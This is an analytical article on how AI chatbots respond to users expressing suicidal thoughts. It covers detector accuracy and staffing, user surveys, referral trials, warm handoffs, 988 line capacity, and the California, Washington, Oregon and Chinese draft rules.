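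Among 900 million weekly users, the more accurate detector would raise about 2.1 million flags a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 4,400 full-time staff. OpenAI can manage with a small team partly because Trusted Contact covers only users who have set it up. If 1% of users did so and were at average risk, their flags would take about 44 reviewers, before allowing for nights and weekends. Offering the feature to everyone, as Wilcox suggests, would therefore mean hiring many more people or accepting longer waits.

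Even the better detector is not nearly accurate enough to justify sending police on the basis of its flags alone. For every million users, officers would visit almost 1,000 people a week who were not at risk. The 1,350 correct flags would not all justify a visit either, since someone can express a plan without being in immediate danger. If one in ten of the people correctly flagged were in immediate danger, only 135 of the 2,349 people flagged, or 6%, would need urgent help. A company should call emergency services only after a person has read the conversation and found specific evidence of immediate danger, such as an attempt in progress. Even then, the company may not know where the user is.

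These percentages are assumptions, except for OpenAI's 0.15%. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often its flags are correct. It could measure this by asking Trusted Contact users, a few days after an alert, whether it was justified, although those in the greatest difficulty might not answer.

### What people in crisis want from a chatbot

Most chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts with a hotline number, which avoids false alarms to third parties but leaves it to the user to make contact. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 US adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates. Survey respondents turned to AI mainly because they feared judgment (33%), had nobody available at the time (32%) or didn't want to burden anyone (26%). Many wanted to vent, and fewer wanted advice or information.

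Afterward, 60% took a step the researchers considered helpful: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One person described the AI as a bridge that got them through the night until they could call their therapist. None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept suggesting it. One became frustrated with the repeated suggestion and went to sleep.

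The survey can't show that chatbots caused the helpful steps, because some people would have taken them anyway. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy group, so most participants may have been comfortable seeking help. Nearly 80% were satisfied with the AI, and people who had a terrible experience may not have volunteered. Only four were actively suicidal at the time. The absence of helpline calls is also not conclusive. If 5% of such users called, a sample of 53 would include no callers about 7% of the time, and not everyone got a referral.

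Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that companies refuse to engage with users in crisis partly to avoid liability. They report that most people in the same survey wanted as much help as possible, including referrals. They compare chatbots to community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders, who learn to recognize a crisis, listen, and connect people to care. In practice, the chatbot would:

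- ask directly about suicidal thoughts and respond according to the answer
- keep talking while it helps the user find someone to contact
- offer to make a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line
- explain that a trained human is more reliable

This fits what Wilcox and other experts want, since the conversation is supposed to end with a handoff to a person. But the same behavior could keep someone talking to the chatbot for hours, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that Anthropic and OpenAI both say safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The two papers in favor of the bridge also share many authors, several of whom work or worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot. Their proposal includes legal protection for companies that follow design guidelines, so an independent test would be particularly valuable.

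### Prompts that lead to a call

A few studies have tested ways to connect people online with human help. Ajmani and colleagues cite research finding that hotline referrals from search engines did little to increase hotline use. They also describe a short program that Dobias and colleagues offered to people who searched Tumblr for terms such as self-harm. The program reduced self-hate, but that doesn't show that anyone contacted a crisis service.

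The closest test of a chatbot's referral took place on Koko, a peer-support app. In a trial published in 2019, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock used software to identify posts by people in crisis. Everyone got a list of crisis services, and a randomly chosen group also got a brief automated exchange about what might stop them from using those services. Among those who answered a follow-up some hours later, the exchange increased the use of crisis services by 23%. This is a relative increase, so if 20% of people would otherwise have used a service, about 25% would do so after the exchange.

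The result supports asking "What would make it hard to call?" instead of repeating the phone number. However, fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up. The researchers also relied on self-reports of whether people used a service, and did not measure later suicide attempts.

A chatbot could go further by staying with the user until a person takes over, which clinicians call a warm handoff. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals. That research involved human providers, and nobody appears to have tested whether a chatbot's handoff works as well. A trial could randomly assign users who disclose suicidal thoughts to receive a phone number, a conversation about barriers, or a direct connection to a counselor, and then track suicide attempts in all three groups.

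Success would also give crisis lines more work. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counted about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats routed through 988 from July 2022 to September 2025, or roughly 114,000 a week. Texts more than tripled over that time. NPR's estimate of 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week is worldwide. If a tenth of them were in the United States and all contacted 988, the line's average weekly volume would more than double. The network passes calls to a backup center after about two minutes and texts after about five, so chatbot companies that send it many more people should help pay for staff to answer them.

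### What the law requires

US state laws on companion chatbots mostly require companies to refer users to help. They do not require a human to review the conversation or follow up. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) compares the two newest laws with California's, known as SB 243:

| | California | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
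| When a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer to crisis services | Refer to crisis services | Refer, then take further steps based on clinical best practice if the thoughts continue |
| Yearly report | To the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | On the company's website | On the company's website |
| Enforcement | Individuals can sue | Individuals can sue under consumer protection law | Individuals can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

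All three require a protocol for handling suicidal thoughts. In Washington and Oregon, companies must publish the protocol before they offer the chatbot, and their yearly reports must include the number of referrals. Referrals are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of whether users reached anyone. A company could count five referrals if its chatbot repeats 988 five times to one frustrated user, but might count none if the chatbot helps the user phone a sister. States could instead ask companies to estimate how many people reached somebody after a referral, using a sample of users who agree to take part.

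Oregon's extra requirement comes closest to the approach Kaveladze and colleagues favor, because a company can't keep repeating the same number if the user goes on talking about suicide. Morgan Lewis doesn't mention a list of acceptable further steps. A warm handoff or an alert to a trusted contact might qualify, but companies will have to work out what counts as clinical best practice for a chatbot even though there have been few trials.

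In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a much stronger duty in its draft rules on human-like AI services. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The regulator could change these terms before adopting them, so the draft doesn't reliably show what the law requires.

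The draft would bring a person into the conversation, which Wilcox says someone with suicidal intent needs. But it would alert a third party automatically, whereas OpenAI leaves that choice to the user and has staff check each case. Software that responds to any explicit mention would flag song lyrics, news stories and jokes as well as people in danger. Users might also learn to avoid the words that trigger a call to their family, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to avoid them.
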